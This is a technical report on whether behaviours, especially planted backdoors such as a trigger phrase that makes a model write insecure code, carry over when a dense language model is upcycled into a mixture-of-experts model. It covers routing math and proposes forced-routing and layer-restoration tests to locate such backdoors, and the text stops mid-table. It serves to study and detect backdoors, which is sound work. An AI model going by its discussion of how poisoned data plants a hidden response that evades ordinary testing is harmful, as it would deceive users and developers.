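# Inherited behaviours in mixture-of-experts models built from dense checkpoints

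## How a dense model becomes a mixture of experts, and what it could pass on

Sparse upcycling is a method of building a large language model from a smaller one that already exists. A developer takes a dense model, which applies all its parameters to every piece of text, and copies some of its layers several times. The developer then adds a small network that selects which copies to use, and trains the resulting model further. This produces a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which the copied layers are the experts. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a way to reduce training costs, and several companies have since released models built with versions of it.

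The copies contain whatever the original layers had learned, including things nobody intended. Suppose a dense model answers ordinary prompts normally but writes code with a security hole whenever the prompt contains a particular odd phrase. A developer who doesn't know this copies the model's layers into eight experts and trains the new model on several hundred billion words of clean text that never contains the phrase. After training, all eight experts might still produce the hidden response, or only two or three of them, or it might be gone.

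No published study appears to have run exactly this test. There is evidence on parts of the problem, such as what copying does mathematically, how far experts drift from the layer they came from, and how well planted behaviours survive further training in dense models. Using that evidence requires knowing what an expert is and which parts of the dense model end up in it.

### Transformer blocks, experts and routers

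A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks that all have the same design. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN), which processes each token's vector separately. The block adds the outputs of these two layers to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Small normalisation layers keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last block, an output layer converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

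Feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters. In Qwen2-7B, a dense model from Alibaba, each token's vector has 3,584 numbers, and each of the 28 blocks has a feed-forward layer that expands the vector to 18,944 numbers and then shrinks it back (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*). That works out to about 5.7 billion feed-forward parameters. Copying each of these layers into eight experts would produce about 46 billion expert parameters, and a token that passed through two experts in each block would use about 11 billion of them.

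In an MoE model, some or all of the blocks have a set of experts in place of the single feed-forward layer. Each expert is a feed-forward network with its own parameters, and a router decides which experts process a given token. The router is usually tiny. It is often a single matrix that multiplies the token's vector and gives one score per expert. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The layer then picks the *k* experts with the highest numbers, which is why the procedure has the name top-*k* routing. It runs only those experts, multiplies each one's output by a gate weight, and adds up the results:

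$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *S(x)* is the set of *k* chosen experts, *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>(x)* is its gate weight.

For example, say a layer has eight experts and *k* is two. For some token, the softmax gives 0.5 to expert 3, 0.3 to expert 7, and small amounts to the other six. Only experts 3 and 7 run, and the layer's output is 0.5 times expert 3's output plus 0.3 times expert 7's. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name. Other models rescale the chosen weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which they add up to *k*. The choice of scaling affects how closely a freshly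 upcycled layer reproduces the dense one.

Each MoE layer has its own experts and its own router, which selects experts separately for each token. Expert 3 in one layer has no special connection with expert 3 in the next. The tokens in a single sentence therefore pass through many combinations of experts, and there is no obvious reason why a behaviour that takes several layers to produce should be confined to one combination.

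The design is attractive because a model can grow without much more computation per token. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 128 experts, where each token uses only four, or about 3%. All 128 still take up memory. Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing.

Routers need some correction during training. Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then receive nearly all the updates. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any correction, its first MoE layer initially sent every token to one expert, later began to use a second, and left the rest almost idle. Most developers who use top-*k* routing therefore add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that grows when tokens pile up in a few places. In its common form it is

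$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where *N* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the router's probability for expert *i*, averaged over a batch of text. With eight experts and one choice per token, a perfectly even spread gives a value of 1, and sending everything to one expert with full confidence gives 8. For an upcycled model, this penalty means that every copy should get a steady share of the new text. It would be surprising to find one expert still sitting there as an untouched replica of the old layer.

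### The basic recipe

Komatsuzaki and colleagues start from a checkpoint, a saved set of a trained model's parameters. This report calls that model the dense parent. The new model has the same number of blocks as the parent, in the same shape. They copy most of the parts once, unchanged: the embedding, attention, normalisation and output layers, and any feed-forward layers the developer chooses to leave dense.

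In the other blocks, the developer copies the feed-forward layer into every expert, so all the experts in a layer start out identical. By default, Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted half of the feed-forward layers and gave each converted layer 32 experts. The router is the only part with no counterpart in the dense parent, so it starts from random values.

Training then resumes. Komatsuzaki and colleagues kept the batch size, learning-rate schedule and weight decay of the original run and added no new data sources. At the first step, an untrained router chooses among identical experts. But the router sends different tokens to different experts, and each expert is updated on its own tokens, so the copies begin to diverge from one another and from the original layer. The attention layers and the other parts that were copied only once also keep changing.

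Their routing differed slightly from the top-*k* procedure above. They used T5, a language model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. In the encoder, they mostly assigned each expert the tokens that scored highest for it, so some tokens got several experts and others got none. The decoder used ordinary top-2 routing.

A test by Muennighoff and colleagues is a closer match for the decoder-only models common today. They took OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, copied each of its feed-forward layers into eight experts with two active per token, and trained the result on another 610 billion tokens. If the dense parent had a planted response, this would be almost exactly the hypothetical case of the code with the security hole.

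Identical experts can be slow to specialise, so many later recipes alter the copies before training resumes. *SPRI* (2026) proposes one such recipe and lists added noise and partial re-initialisation among the earlier attempts.

Developers upcycle to reuse the training a dense model has already had. In the experiments of Komatsuzaki and colleagues, upcycled versions of T5-Large and T5-Base beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after 46% and 55% extra training respectively. The saving was clearer for one of their image models, which needed 13% more training time to reach a certain gain in accuracy when upcycled and 58% more when kept dense. The advantage over an MoE model trained from scratch fades in a long enough run, which is why Tao and colleagues decided against upcycling for their own models. Still, the technique is now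 fairly routine. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes it as a feature of NVIDIA's training library.

The team that upcycles a dense model does not have to train it. Komatsuzaki and colleagues point out that many trained models are publicly available, and for their larger T5 experiments they started from official checkpoints instead of training their own. A team that downloads a checkpoint may know little about the data it was trained on. Using such a checkpoint is the most plausible way for a backdoor to get into an MoE model without its developers noticing.

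### Dispositions, backdoors and what can happen to them

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input, such as refusing harmful requests or answering in the language of the question. A backdoor is a planted disposition that shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word, a phrase or a formatting feature. An attacker would typically plant it by slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the desired response. The model behaves much as it did before on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

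Backdoors are useful for studying inheritance, even outside security research. If an upcycled model refuses harmful requests, it may have inherited that behaviour from the dense parent or learned it again from the new training data, and it is hard to tell which. Clean text does not teach a model to respond to a backdoor's secret phrase, so if the response is there after upcycling, it almost certainly came from the parent.

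Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the planted response. If the planted response is insecure code and the model writes it on 190 of 200 triggered prompts, the ASR is 95%. Models without the backdoor sometimes write insecure code too, so the ASR should be compared with a baseline. Researchers usually get one by running the same prompts through a clean model, or by running the backdoored model without the trigger.

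There are three possible outcomes for a behaviour that the dense parent had:

- **Persistence** means that the behaviour stays in every expert.
- **Confinement** means that it stays in only some of the experts.
- **Washing out** means that all the experts lose it.

Each MoE layer has its own experts, so these terms apply to each layer separately. A response could persist in the early layers but be confined in the later ones.

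The same ASR for the whole model can result from different distributions of the behaviour across experts. Suppose the ASR falls from 95% in the dense parent to 50% after upcycling. Half the experts might still carry the response at full strength, so that it appears whenever the router picks them, or every expert might carry a weakened version. Removing a few experts would help in the first case but do little in the second. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to interfere with the routing, for instance by forcing tokens through one chosen expert or by switching experts off, and then measure the ASR again.

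Upcycling copies the attention layers only once, and every token passes through them regardless of the router's choices. A trigger at the start of a prompt can affect a word much later in the answer only if attention carries the information there, so most backdoors probably depend at least partly on these layers. If a backdoor depends mostly on them, the response could survive upcycling in full and would be hard to attribute to any one expert.

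### Which models began as dense ones

Developers do not always say how a model began, so some attributions are much firmer than others. The best-documented recent case is Marco-MoE, a family of multilingual models that Alibaba International Digital Commerce released in April 2026. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names the dense model used as the starting point, and the team published the weights, data and training recipe. Developers have also stated the origins of two older Qwen models, one in a model card and the other in the Qwen2 report, and of the multimodal model presented in *Mamoda2.5* (2026).

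| Model | Dense parent | Source of the attribution | How sure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-Nano-Base, Marco-Mini-Base | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Jiang and colleagues (developers) | Very sure |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Qwen2-7B | Yang and colleagues (developers) | Sure about the parent, less so about the method |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen (developer) | Sure |
| Mamoda2.5 | Wan2.2 5B | *Mamoda2.5* (developers) | Sure |
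| MiniCPM (MoE version) | Not named | Muennighoff and colleagues | Likely, but second-hand |
| Mixtral | Presumably Mistral-7B | Muennighoff and colleagues, as a report | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear exactly how Qwen2-57B-A14B's developers turned copies of the dense model's parameters into experts. Yang and colleagues write that they shuffled the copied parameters, cut small experts out of them, and randomly re-initialised half of each expert before training on another 4.5 trillion tokens. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025), which proposes a similar technique, says this description is too brief and ambiguous to tell whether the two methods are the same.

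Mixtral is the best-known model in the table, but the evidence that it was upcycled is the weakest. Muennighoff and colleagues say only that it "reportedly" used upcycling. Yang and colleagues mention the step from Mistral-7B to Mixtral 8x7B as an example of a design in which each expert is the same size as the dense model's feed-forward layer. The sizes would match whether the developers copied the layers or reused only their dimensions and trained the experts from random values, so I would not base an argument about inherited behaviour on Mixtral.

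How the experts were made matters as much as which dense model they came from. The developers of Qwen2-57B-A14B, Marco-MoE and Mamoda2.5 all changed the copies or gave each expert only part of the original layer, so none of these models is a case of plain copying. The clearest documented cases of plain copying are research models, namely the T5 and image models of Komatsuzaki and colleagues and the OLMo-1B test. After running that test, the OLMoE developers trained their released model from scratch.

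## What copying guarantees, and what further training can change

Right after plain copying, all the experts in a layer are identical, so we can use a few lines of algebra to work out exactly what the new model does with any input. The effects of further training are much harder to reason about, but the way training signals reach the experts gives some idea of which behaviours should survive and what an experimenter would have to measure to find out.

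### Before training, routing makes no difference

If every expert computes the same function *E*, that function comes out of the MoE layer's weighted sum:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E(x) = \Big(\sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\Big)\,E(x)$$

When the gate weights add up to one, the layer outputs *E(x)*, exactly what the parent's feed-forward layer would have produced, regardless of which experts the router picks or how it divides the weight between them.

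The whole model therefore gives the same output as its parent. The embedding layer is a copy, so the first block receives the same vectors as in the parent. Its attention layer is also a copy, and its MoE layer gives the same output as the layer it replaced, so the second block receives the same vectors too, and so on up to the final probabilities. If the parent gives a planted response on 95% of triggered prompts, the upcycled model does as well. Forcing every token through expert 5 in every layer would still give 95%, because at this point every behaviour is in every expert.

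*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) calls this function preservation and uses it to explain why the upcycled models started with a lower loss when the dense parent had trained for longer. A backdoor would barely affect the loss, which is averaged over ordinary text, but the algebra holds for rare inputs as well as common ones.

### When the gate weights do not add up to one

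In models that do not rescale the chosen experts' gate weights, those weights initially sum to well below one. A freshly initialised router is close to uniform, so with eight experts each gets a weight of about 1/8. If two are chosen, their weights sum to about 1/4, and the layer's output shrinks to about a quarter of the parent's.

*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case, including experts smaller than the parent's layer. With *N* experts, *k* of them active and each 1/*G* the size of the original layer, the output shrinks to *k*/(*NG*) of its original size, provided that the active experts together cover the whole layer equally. With 64 experts of one-eighth size and eight active, the output shrinks to 1/64.

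Each expert is still a perfect copy in this case. But the block adds the layer's output to the token's vector, and a much smaller addition may no longer be enough to produce the planted response. A test of the whole model at this point could therefore show a low attack success rate (ASR).

One remedy is to pick the top *k* experts first and apply the softmax only to them, which makes the weights add up to one. He et al. found that training worked better with the usual order, in which the softmax comes first, possibly because it preserves information in the absolute size of the router's scores. They therefore kept that order and enlarged the experts' weights instead. In the 15-billion-parameter model they started from, an expert multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, squares the positive results, and multiplies by a second matrix, so scaling both matrices by *c* scales the output by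 *c*³. If the output has shrunk to one quarter, *c* must be the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. This restores the parent's function only approximately, since a random router is never perfectly uniform.

The original sparse upcycling experiments did not preserve the function of the T5 language models. Komatsuzaki and colleagues rescaled the gate weights for image models but not for language models, where rescaling lowered the average SuperGLUE score from 79.3% to 78.8%. With 32 experts and two per token, a uniform router would reduce the output of each converted decoder layer to about a sixteenth of its original size. They also report that further training reduces the effect of many differences in the starting point. This is expected for ordinary abilities, because the model's loss on ordinary text is higher until the layers' outputs are large enough again. The same correction would probably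 help restore a planted response, even though no training text contains the trigger.

### When a token reaches no expert

In Expert Choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, as in the T5 encoder. This breaks the equivalence in another way, because it can leave some tokens with no expert. If 32 experts picked independently at random, about 13% of tokens would be left out with an average of two experts per token, since (1 − 2/32)³² is about 0.13, and about 36% with an average of one. Real selections are not independent, so these figures are only rough.

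Komatsuzaki and colleagues note that the upcycled model matches its dense parent exactly only for tokens processed by at least one expert, and only if the gate weights are rescaled. If a token has no expert, the mixture-of-experts layer adds nothing to its vector. In their image models, accuracy initially fell more when they converted the lowest layers and when they used more experts.

This could make a backdoor unreliable without removing it from any expert. If no expert takes the trigger token in the layer that normally recognises it, the planted response may fail. Whether an expert takes a token depends partly on the other tokens in the same group, so the same prompt could trigger the backdoor in one batch but not in another. Top-*k* routing can have a similar problem if the developer limits how many tokens each expert may process. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts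 Models with Megatron Core*, these limits are optional in NVIDIA's library, and tokens above the limit skip the experts. An ASR test should be run with the limits switched off.

### How much of the parent an altered expert contains

Some recipes alter the copies so that the experts differ from the start, which loses some of this equivalence. The effect on an inherited behaviour depends on how the feed-forward layer produces it. The layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the token's vector and multiplies a fixed output vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum of the resulting vectors. A backdoor might depend on a few neurons that activate strongly on the trigger, or on small contributions from thousands.

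Some recipes give each expert only a shard of the layer, a subset of its neurons. One of He and colleagues' models has 64 experts, each with one-eighth of the parent's neurons, so there are eight copies of each shard. Eight experts process each token, and a token needs one copy of every shard to get the parent's output. If the router picked eight experts at random, it would assemble a full set only about 0.4% of the time and would miss two or three shards on average. When the researchers split the layer without correcting for this, the loss was very high and never returned to its original level.

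Their solution, called virtual groups, gives identical router weights to experts that hold complementary shards. Their scores tie, so the router selects them together and each token gets a full set. NVIDIA's library includes the method. A full set of experts starts out with all of the parent's behaviours, but a single expert does not. If a backdoor depended on neurons in just one shard, the cutting, rather than any specialisation, would confine it to eight of the 64 experts from the beginning. If the backdoor depended on the whole layer, no single expert would have all of it.

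Partial re-initialisation keeps each copy at full size but replaces some of its weights with random ones. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, *Drop-Upcycling* picks neurons at random in each copy, redraws all their weights from a normal distribution with matching mean and variance, and leaves the other neurons unchanged. If a developer did this to half of the neurons in each of eight experts, a backdoor that depends on one neuron would survive in about four of them. A backdoor that needs three particular neurons would survive intact in about one.

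*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a version that redraws individual weights, each with a probability of 0.55. A neuron has thousands of weights, so practically no neuron would survive untouched, and nearly all would keep a weaker, noisier version of their original function. A backdoor would therefore be faint in every expert, rather than intact in some and absent from others. However, the recipe also adds a shared expert, an unchanged copy of the parent's layer, so every token passes through a full copy of the behaviour at the start of training.

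*Reversible Foundations* (2026), about the training of a 120-billion-parameter MoE model, also recommends putting the parent's layer in a shared expert. The model's developers built the other experts from overlapping subsets of the parent's neurons. They had tried rotating the copied weights to make the experts as different as possible, but rejected this because it destroyed the parent's function and left the model with a nearly random loss before training. The rotation would presumably also have destroyed any backdoor in those layers, along with almost everything useful the parent had learned.

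*SPRI* cautions that milder changes can also damage a model's knowledge if little training follows. The benefits of making the experts different are also uncertain. He et al. re-initialised half of the expert weights in a 2-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement, but they lacked the compute to test a larger one.

*MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parent's feed-forward weights fixed. Each expert is a mask that switches off half of the connections in the parent's layer, and training changes only which connections are off. The main setup has four experts, and more than half of the connections that each one keeps are common to all four. From the reported overlap, any two experts share about 74% of their connections. A behaviour that depends on the common connections has a good chance of persisting in every expert. If it depends on other connections, the masks could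 confine it to some experts or silence it, but the original weights would still be in the file, and a different mask could bring it back.

| Recipe | What one routed expert starts with |
|---|---|
| Plain copying (Komatsuzaki and colleagues) | The parent's whole layer |
| Virtual groups (He and colleagues) | One shard, for example one-eighth of the neurons |
| Marco-Nano and Marco-Mini (Jiang and colleagues) | One-eighth or one-quarter of the neurons, some of them redrawn |
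| *Mamoda2.5* | A random 1,024 of the parent's 14,336 neurons |
| *Drop-Upcycling* | A full-size layer in which some neurons are random |
| *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* | A full-size layer with about 45% of the parent's weights |
| *MASKerade* | Half of the parent's connections, with their original values |

### How identical experts begin to differ

Training lowers the loss by adjusting each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter. For the parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>* of expert *i*, the gradient is

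$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_{x:\,i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,J_i(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y(x)}$$

where *J<sub>i</sub>(x)* describes how the expert's output on token *x* depends on its parameters. The sum includes only the tokens that the router sends to expert *i*. Two identical experts that always received the same tokens with the same gate weights would stay identical forever, so the copies can diverge only if the router treats them differently.

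At first the router has little to go on. If the gate weights of the chosen experts add up to one, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the router's score for one of them, then

$$\frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial s_j} = g_j(x)\,\big(E_j(x) - y(x)\big)$$

With identical experts, *E<sub>j</sub>(x)* equals *y(x)* and the right-hand side is zero. The language-modelling loss therefore gives the router no gradient, since sending a token to a different expert would not change the output. The router's random initial weights determine the first division of tokens, and only the load-balancing loss adjusts it. Related tokens still tend to end up with the same experts, because a random matrix gives similar scores to similar vectors.

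If the gate weights do not add up to one, the language-modelling loss does affect the router, but it can only raise or lower the total gate weight, not favour one identical expert over another. After upcycling, the total is usually too small. Increasing it means raising the scores of the experts the router has already picked and lowering the rest, which reinforces the initial random choice. This may partly explain why He and colleagues got dead experts when they trained without a load-balancing loss.

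*Router Upcycling* (2025) builds the routers from the parent's attention layers instead of initialising them randomly. If the parent has a backdoor and its attention layers already process triggered text differently, these routers might separate that text from other text from the first training step.

Once the experts differ a little, the router begins to get a useful signal. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses this stage in a simplified model with two experts and a nearly balanced router. A small imbalance in the router either grows or fades, depending on the data and on how the experts differ. The analysis treats the difference between the experts as almost fixed, so it describes only the start of specialisation.

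The parent's own training also matters. Liew and colleagues fit their results with the formula

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + C$$

where *D*<sub>1</sub> is the number of tokens used to train the dense parent, *D*<sub>2</sub> is the number used after upcycling, and the other letters are constants. The more tokens the parent has had, the more slowly the loss falls with further training. Their explanation is that copies of a heavily trained layer are already near a good solution and have trouble diversifying. If so, behaviours in popular open checkpoints, which typically come from very long training runs, might be more likely to stay in every expert. They describe the explanation as intuitive, though, and the loss curves don't test it directly.

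### Which behaviours a training step changes

Suppose *t* is the vector that reaches an expert when the trigger is in the prompt. Training on clean tokens can still change the expert's output on *t*. For one small step of gradient descent with learning rate *η*, the change is approximately

$$\Delta E_i(t) \approx -\eta \sum_{x:\,i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,K_i(t,x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y(x)}, \qquad K_i(t,x) = J_i(t)\,J_i(x)^{\top}$$

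The factor *K<sub>i</sub>(t,x)* measures how far a change made for token *x* carries over to the triggered input. For a simple expert with an input matrix *W*<sub>1</sub> and an output matrix *W*<sub>2</sub>, it works out as

$$K_i(t,x) = \big(h(t)\cdot h(x)\big)\,I + (t\cdot x)\,W_2\,D(t)\,D(x)\,W_2^{\top}$$

Here *h* is the list of neuron activations, *D* is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each neuron's activation function, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is large when the two inputs activate the same neurons. The second is large when their vectors point in similar directions and the same neurons are responsive to both. If the activation function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, an inactive neuron has zero activation and zero slope, so it drops out of both terms.

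For example, say an expert has four neurons. The trigger gives activations of (0, 0, 5, 0), and a clean token gives (2, 1, 0, 3). No neuron is active on both, so training on the clean token has no effect on the output for the trigger. If the clean token gave (2, 1, 1, 3) instead, training on it would also alter the third neuron and might strengthen or weaken the planted response.

To a first approximation, further training changes an expert's response to a trigger only to the extent that the tokens it trains on resemble the triggered input, so a backdoor with a very unusual trigger should tend to persist. Ordinary text constantly exercises habits such as answering in the language of the question, so training may reinforce or rewrite them in each expert.

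The argument also implies that a backdoor would fade fastest in the experts that process its trigger and last longest in experts that the trigger rarely reaches. Routers send similar vectors to the same experts, so the experts that process the trigger also train on the clean tokens most like it. The usual attack success rate (ASR) would then understate how much of the backdoor remained. This prediction relies on an approximation for small steps, and several things could make it wrong over a long training run.

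Weight decay is the simplest way further training can weaken an inherited behaviour. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not any token has used it. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that gets no gradient falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps. A ReLU neuron's contribution scales with both its input and output weights, so it falls to about 14%. Gradients from ordinary text keep useful weights large, but a neuron that activates only on a trigger gets none from that text. Since all experts normally have the same decay rate, the behaviour would fade in all of them rather than become confined to a few.

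The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, the most common one, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Even a slight resemblance between clean tokens and the trigger could therefore have a considerable effect after thousands of steps.

Further training can also weaken an inherited behaviour through changes outside the experts. The attention, embedding and normalisation layers continue to train on all the text, so the vector that reaches an expert when the trigger is present gradually changes. An expert could still respond to the old vector exactly as before but never receive it again. This would weaken the behaviour across all the experts at once.

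Finally, some of the neurons that respond to the trigger almost certainly respond to ordinary text too, because language models tend to represent many features with overlapping groups of neurons, and most current models use smooth activation functions under which neurons are rarely completely inactive. For a backdoor to end up in only some of the experts, this overlap would have to differ a good deal between them. Load balancing does not rule this out, because it gives the experts similar amounts of text but not necessarily similar kinds.

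### An invented example with eight experts

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model gives the planted response with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−logit</sup>), where the logit is a single number. In the dense parent, the logit is −3 without the trigger, so the probability is about 5%. When the trigger is present, one feed-forward layer adds 6, which raises the logit to 3 and the probability to about 95%.

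A developer copies the layer into eight experts, with two active per token and equal gate weights of one half. After training, four experts still add the full 6 and the other four add only 20% of it, or 1.2. The layer's contribution is the average of the two chosen experts:

| Chosen pair | Added to the logit | Final logit | Probability of the response | Number of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
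| Two strong experts | 6.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 6 |
| One strong, one weak | 3.6 | 0.6 | 65% | 16 |
| Two weak experts | 1.2 | −1.8 | 14% | 6 |

If all 28 pairs are equally likely, the overall ASR is about 60%. But a trained router does not choose pairs at random. If it sent triggered tokens to two weak experts, the ASR would be 14%, and a later change in routing could bring it back to 95% without altering any expert.

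The ASR would also be 60% if all eight experts had weakened equally and each kept 57% of the original effect.

The two cases are even harder to tell apart if many layers contribute. Suppose 16 layers contribute equally to the effect of 6, and each has four strong and four weak experts and its own random pairs. The variation between layers then mostly averages out, and on a typical prompt the probability is between about 55% and 73%. The model appears to have a uniformly weaker backdoor, even though the behaviour is unevenly distributed in every layer.

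### Tests that could tell the outcomes apart

An experimenter should first check whether the behaviour depends on the feed-forward layers. Someone who planted the backdoor would normally have a clean version of the same dense model. They could replace the backdoored parent's attention layers with the clean ones and measure the ASR, then repeat the test with only the feed-forward layers replaced. If the response survives replacing the feed-forward layers but not the attention layers, there is little point in looking for it in particular experts. If each replacement removes it, both kinds of layer are necessary, and tests on the experts can locate only part of the mechanism. The experimenter could also freeze everything except the feed-forward layers when planting the backdoor, so that the new behaviour has to go into the parts that upcycling copies.

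The most direct test of the experts is forced routing. The experimenter overrides the router in one layer, sends every token through a single expert with a gate weight of one, and measures the attack success rate (ASR), repeating this for each expert. In the invented example with one layer, the ASR would be 95% for four experts and 14% for the other four. If all the experts had weakened equally, it would be about 60% for each. If the behaviour had persisted fully in every expert, each would give 95%, and if it had disappeared completely, each would give the 5% baseline.

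Experimenters can check that the test works before any training. At that point, a plainly copied model should give exactly the parent's ASR whichever expert they force, as long as the gate weights add up to one. Any other result means the code has a mistake.

After training, an expert may do badly on tokens it does not normally process, so forced routing could remove the planted response simply by making the whole model work poorly. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test without a backdoor. They replaced the trained router in a masked version of Qwen3-1.7B with a random one, and accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, fell from 62.0% to 59.3%. When they kept the trained router but shuffled which expert each of its outputs selected, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The model still worked reasonably well in both cases, but its experts share most of their connections, and experts that have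 diverged further might do worse. Each forced run therefore needs its own baseline, such as the same prompts without the trigger and a measure of the loss on ordinary text.

The test also needs adjusting for other designs. If the experts are shards, the experimenter has to force a complementary set, because one shard cannot reproduce the parent's layer alone. A shared expert needs a separate test in which the experimenter switches it off. If the behaviour depends on many layers, forcing experts in just one layer changes very little. In the 16-layer version of the example, replacing a typical pair with a strong expert in one layer raises the logit by only 0.15, or about three percentage points of ASR. It would be better to measure the logit directly or force experts in several layers at once.

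Layer restoration leaves the router alone and replaces one expert with the parent's original feed-forward layer to test whether the ASR rises. In the invented example with random pairs, restoring a weak expert raises the ASR from 60% to 70%, and restoring a strong one has no effect. If all eight experts had weakened equally, restoring any one of them would raise it to about 66%. This test disturbs the model less than forced routing does, but it provides little information about experts that the router rarely uses for triggered prompts.

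| Outcome | Forcing one expert at a time | Restoring one expert at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence at full strength | High ASR for every expert | Little or no change |
| Equal weakening | Similar, lower ASR for every expert | A rise for each expert in use |
| Confinement | High for some experts, low for others | A rise only for weakened experts in use |
| Washing out | Near the baseline for every expert | A rise for each expert in use, if the rest of the mechanism still works |

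A low ASR under forced routing can result from changes to the experts or to the layers around them, so it does not prove that the experts have lost the behaviour. To separate the two causes, the experimenter can restore all of the parent's feed-forward layers at once, with gate weights that add up to one, so that every feed-forward computation is the same as in the parent. If the response is still missing, the cause must be in the attention, embedding, normalisation or output layers.

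## How far experts move from their dense parent: measurements of weights and outputs

Forced routing and layer restoration need a model with a known planted behaviour. Researchers who study upcycling have mostly taken measurements that don't need one, such as how closely the experts' weights still match the parent's and how much the model's outputs have changed. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DeRS*, provide the most direct figures on weights. Other studies mainly followed outputs or loss, and the amount of training after upcycling varied enormously:

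| Study | Upcycled model | Training after upcycling | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MoE-LLaVA-Phi, 4 experts per layer | Fine-tuning on about 665,000 image-and-text examples | Similarity of weights |
| *SPRI* | Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, 8 routed experts and a shared one | One pass over about 6,900 hours of speech | Differences between experts at the start, divergence of outputs from the parent |
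| Liew and colleagues | Parents of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 4 to 32 experts | 37 billion tokens for the largest model they benchmarked | Loss |
| The OLMo-1B test | 8 experts per layer | 610 billion tokens | Loss and benchmark scores |

### Weights after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues write each trained expert as the parent's layer plus a difference:

$$W_i = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_i$$

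Here *W*<sub>base</sub> is the set of weights that every expert started with, and Δ<sub>i</sub> is everything that training has changed in expert *i*. To compare two sets of weights, they treated each one as a long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Two identical lists score 1, and two unrelated random lists score about 0.

MoE-LLaVA-Phi answers questions about images. Its language part comes from Phi-2, a dense model with 2.7 billion parameters, and every second block has four experts, two of which are active for each token. After fine-tuning, the similarity between each expert and the parent's layer, and between any two experts, was above 0.999 in the first and last MoE layers. If the overall size of the weights stayed the same, each difference was less than about 4.5% of the size of the original weights.

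We can't infer much from this about models that train on hundreds of billions of tokens after upcycling. Fine-tuning is short by comparison, and MoE-LLaVA's developers had already fine-tuned the dense parent on other image data before they copied its layers, so the experts had less left to learn.

Cosine similarity also ignores the scale of the weights. If training halved every weight in a two-matrix ReLU layer, the similarity to the parent would still be exactly 1, but the layer's output would fall to a quarter. Weight decay could therefore weaken an inherited behaviour more than this measurement shows.

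It also matters whether the experts moved together or in different directions. A change shared by all experts can strengthen or erase a behaviour throughout the model, but a behaviour can become confined to particular experts only if they change differently. Very precise cosine similarities could help distinguish the two cases. If the experts had all moved the same distance in unrelated directions, the gap between the cosine and 1 would be about twice as large for two experts as for an expert and its parent. If they had moved together, two experts would be more similar to each other than to the parent. Knowing only that every value is above 0.999 is not enough to tell which happened.

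### How much the model depends on the differences

Huang and colleagues wanted to compress upcycled models, so they also tested how precisely a model needs to store these differences. They deleted a random share of the numbers in each Δ<sub>i</sub> and scaled up the rest to compensate. After deleting 90%, for example, they multiplied the remaining numbers by 10.

The deletion experiments covered three image models with different dense parents and several other models, including Coder-MoE, a programming model built from DeepSeek-Coder-Base-1.3B. Every block of Coder-MoE has four routed experts and a shared expert, all of which began as copies of the parent's layer. In the table below, TextVQA tests question answering about text in images, and HumanEval tests Python programming. The Coder-MoE figures are for deletions in both the shared and routed experts.

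| Model and test | Full differences | 90% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
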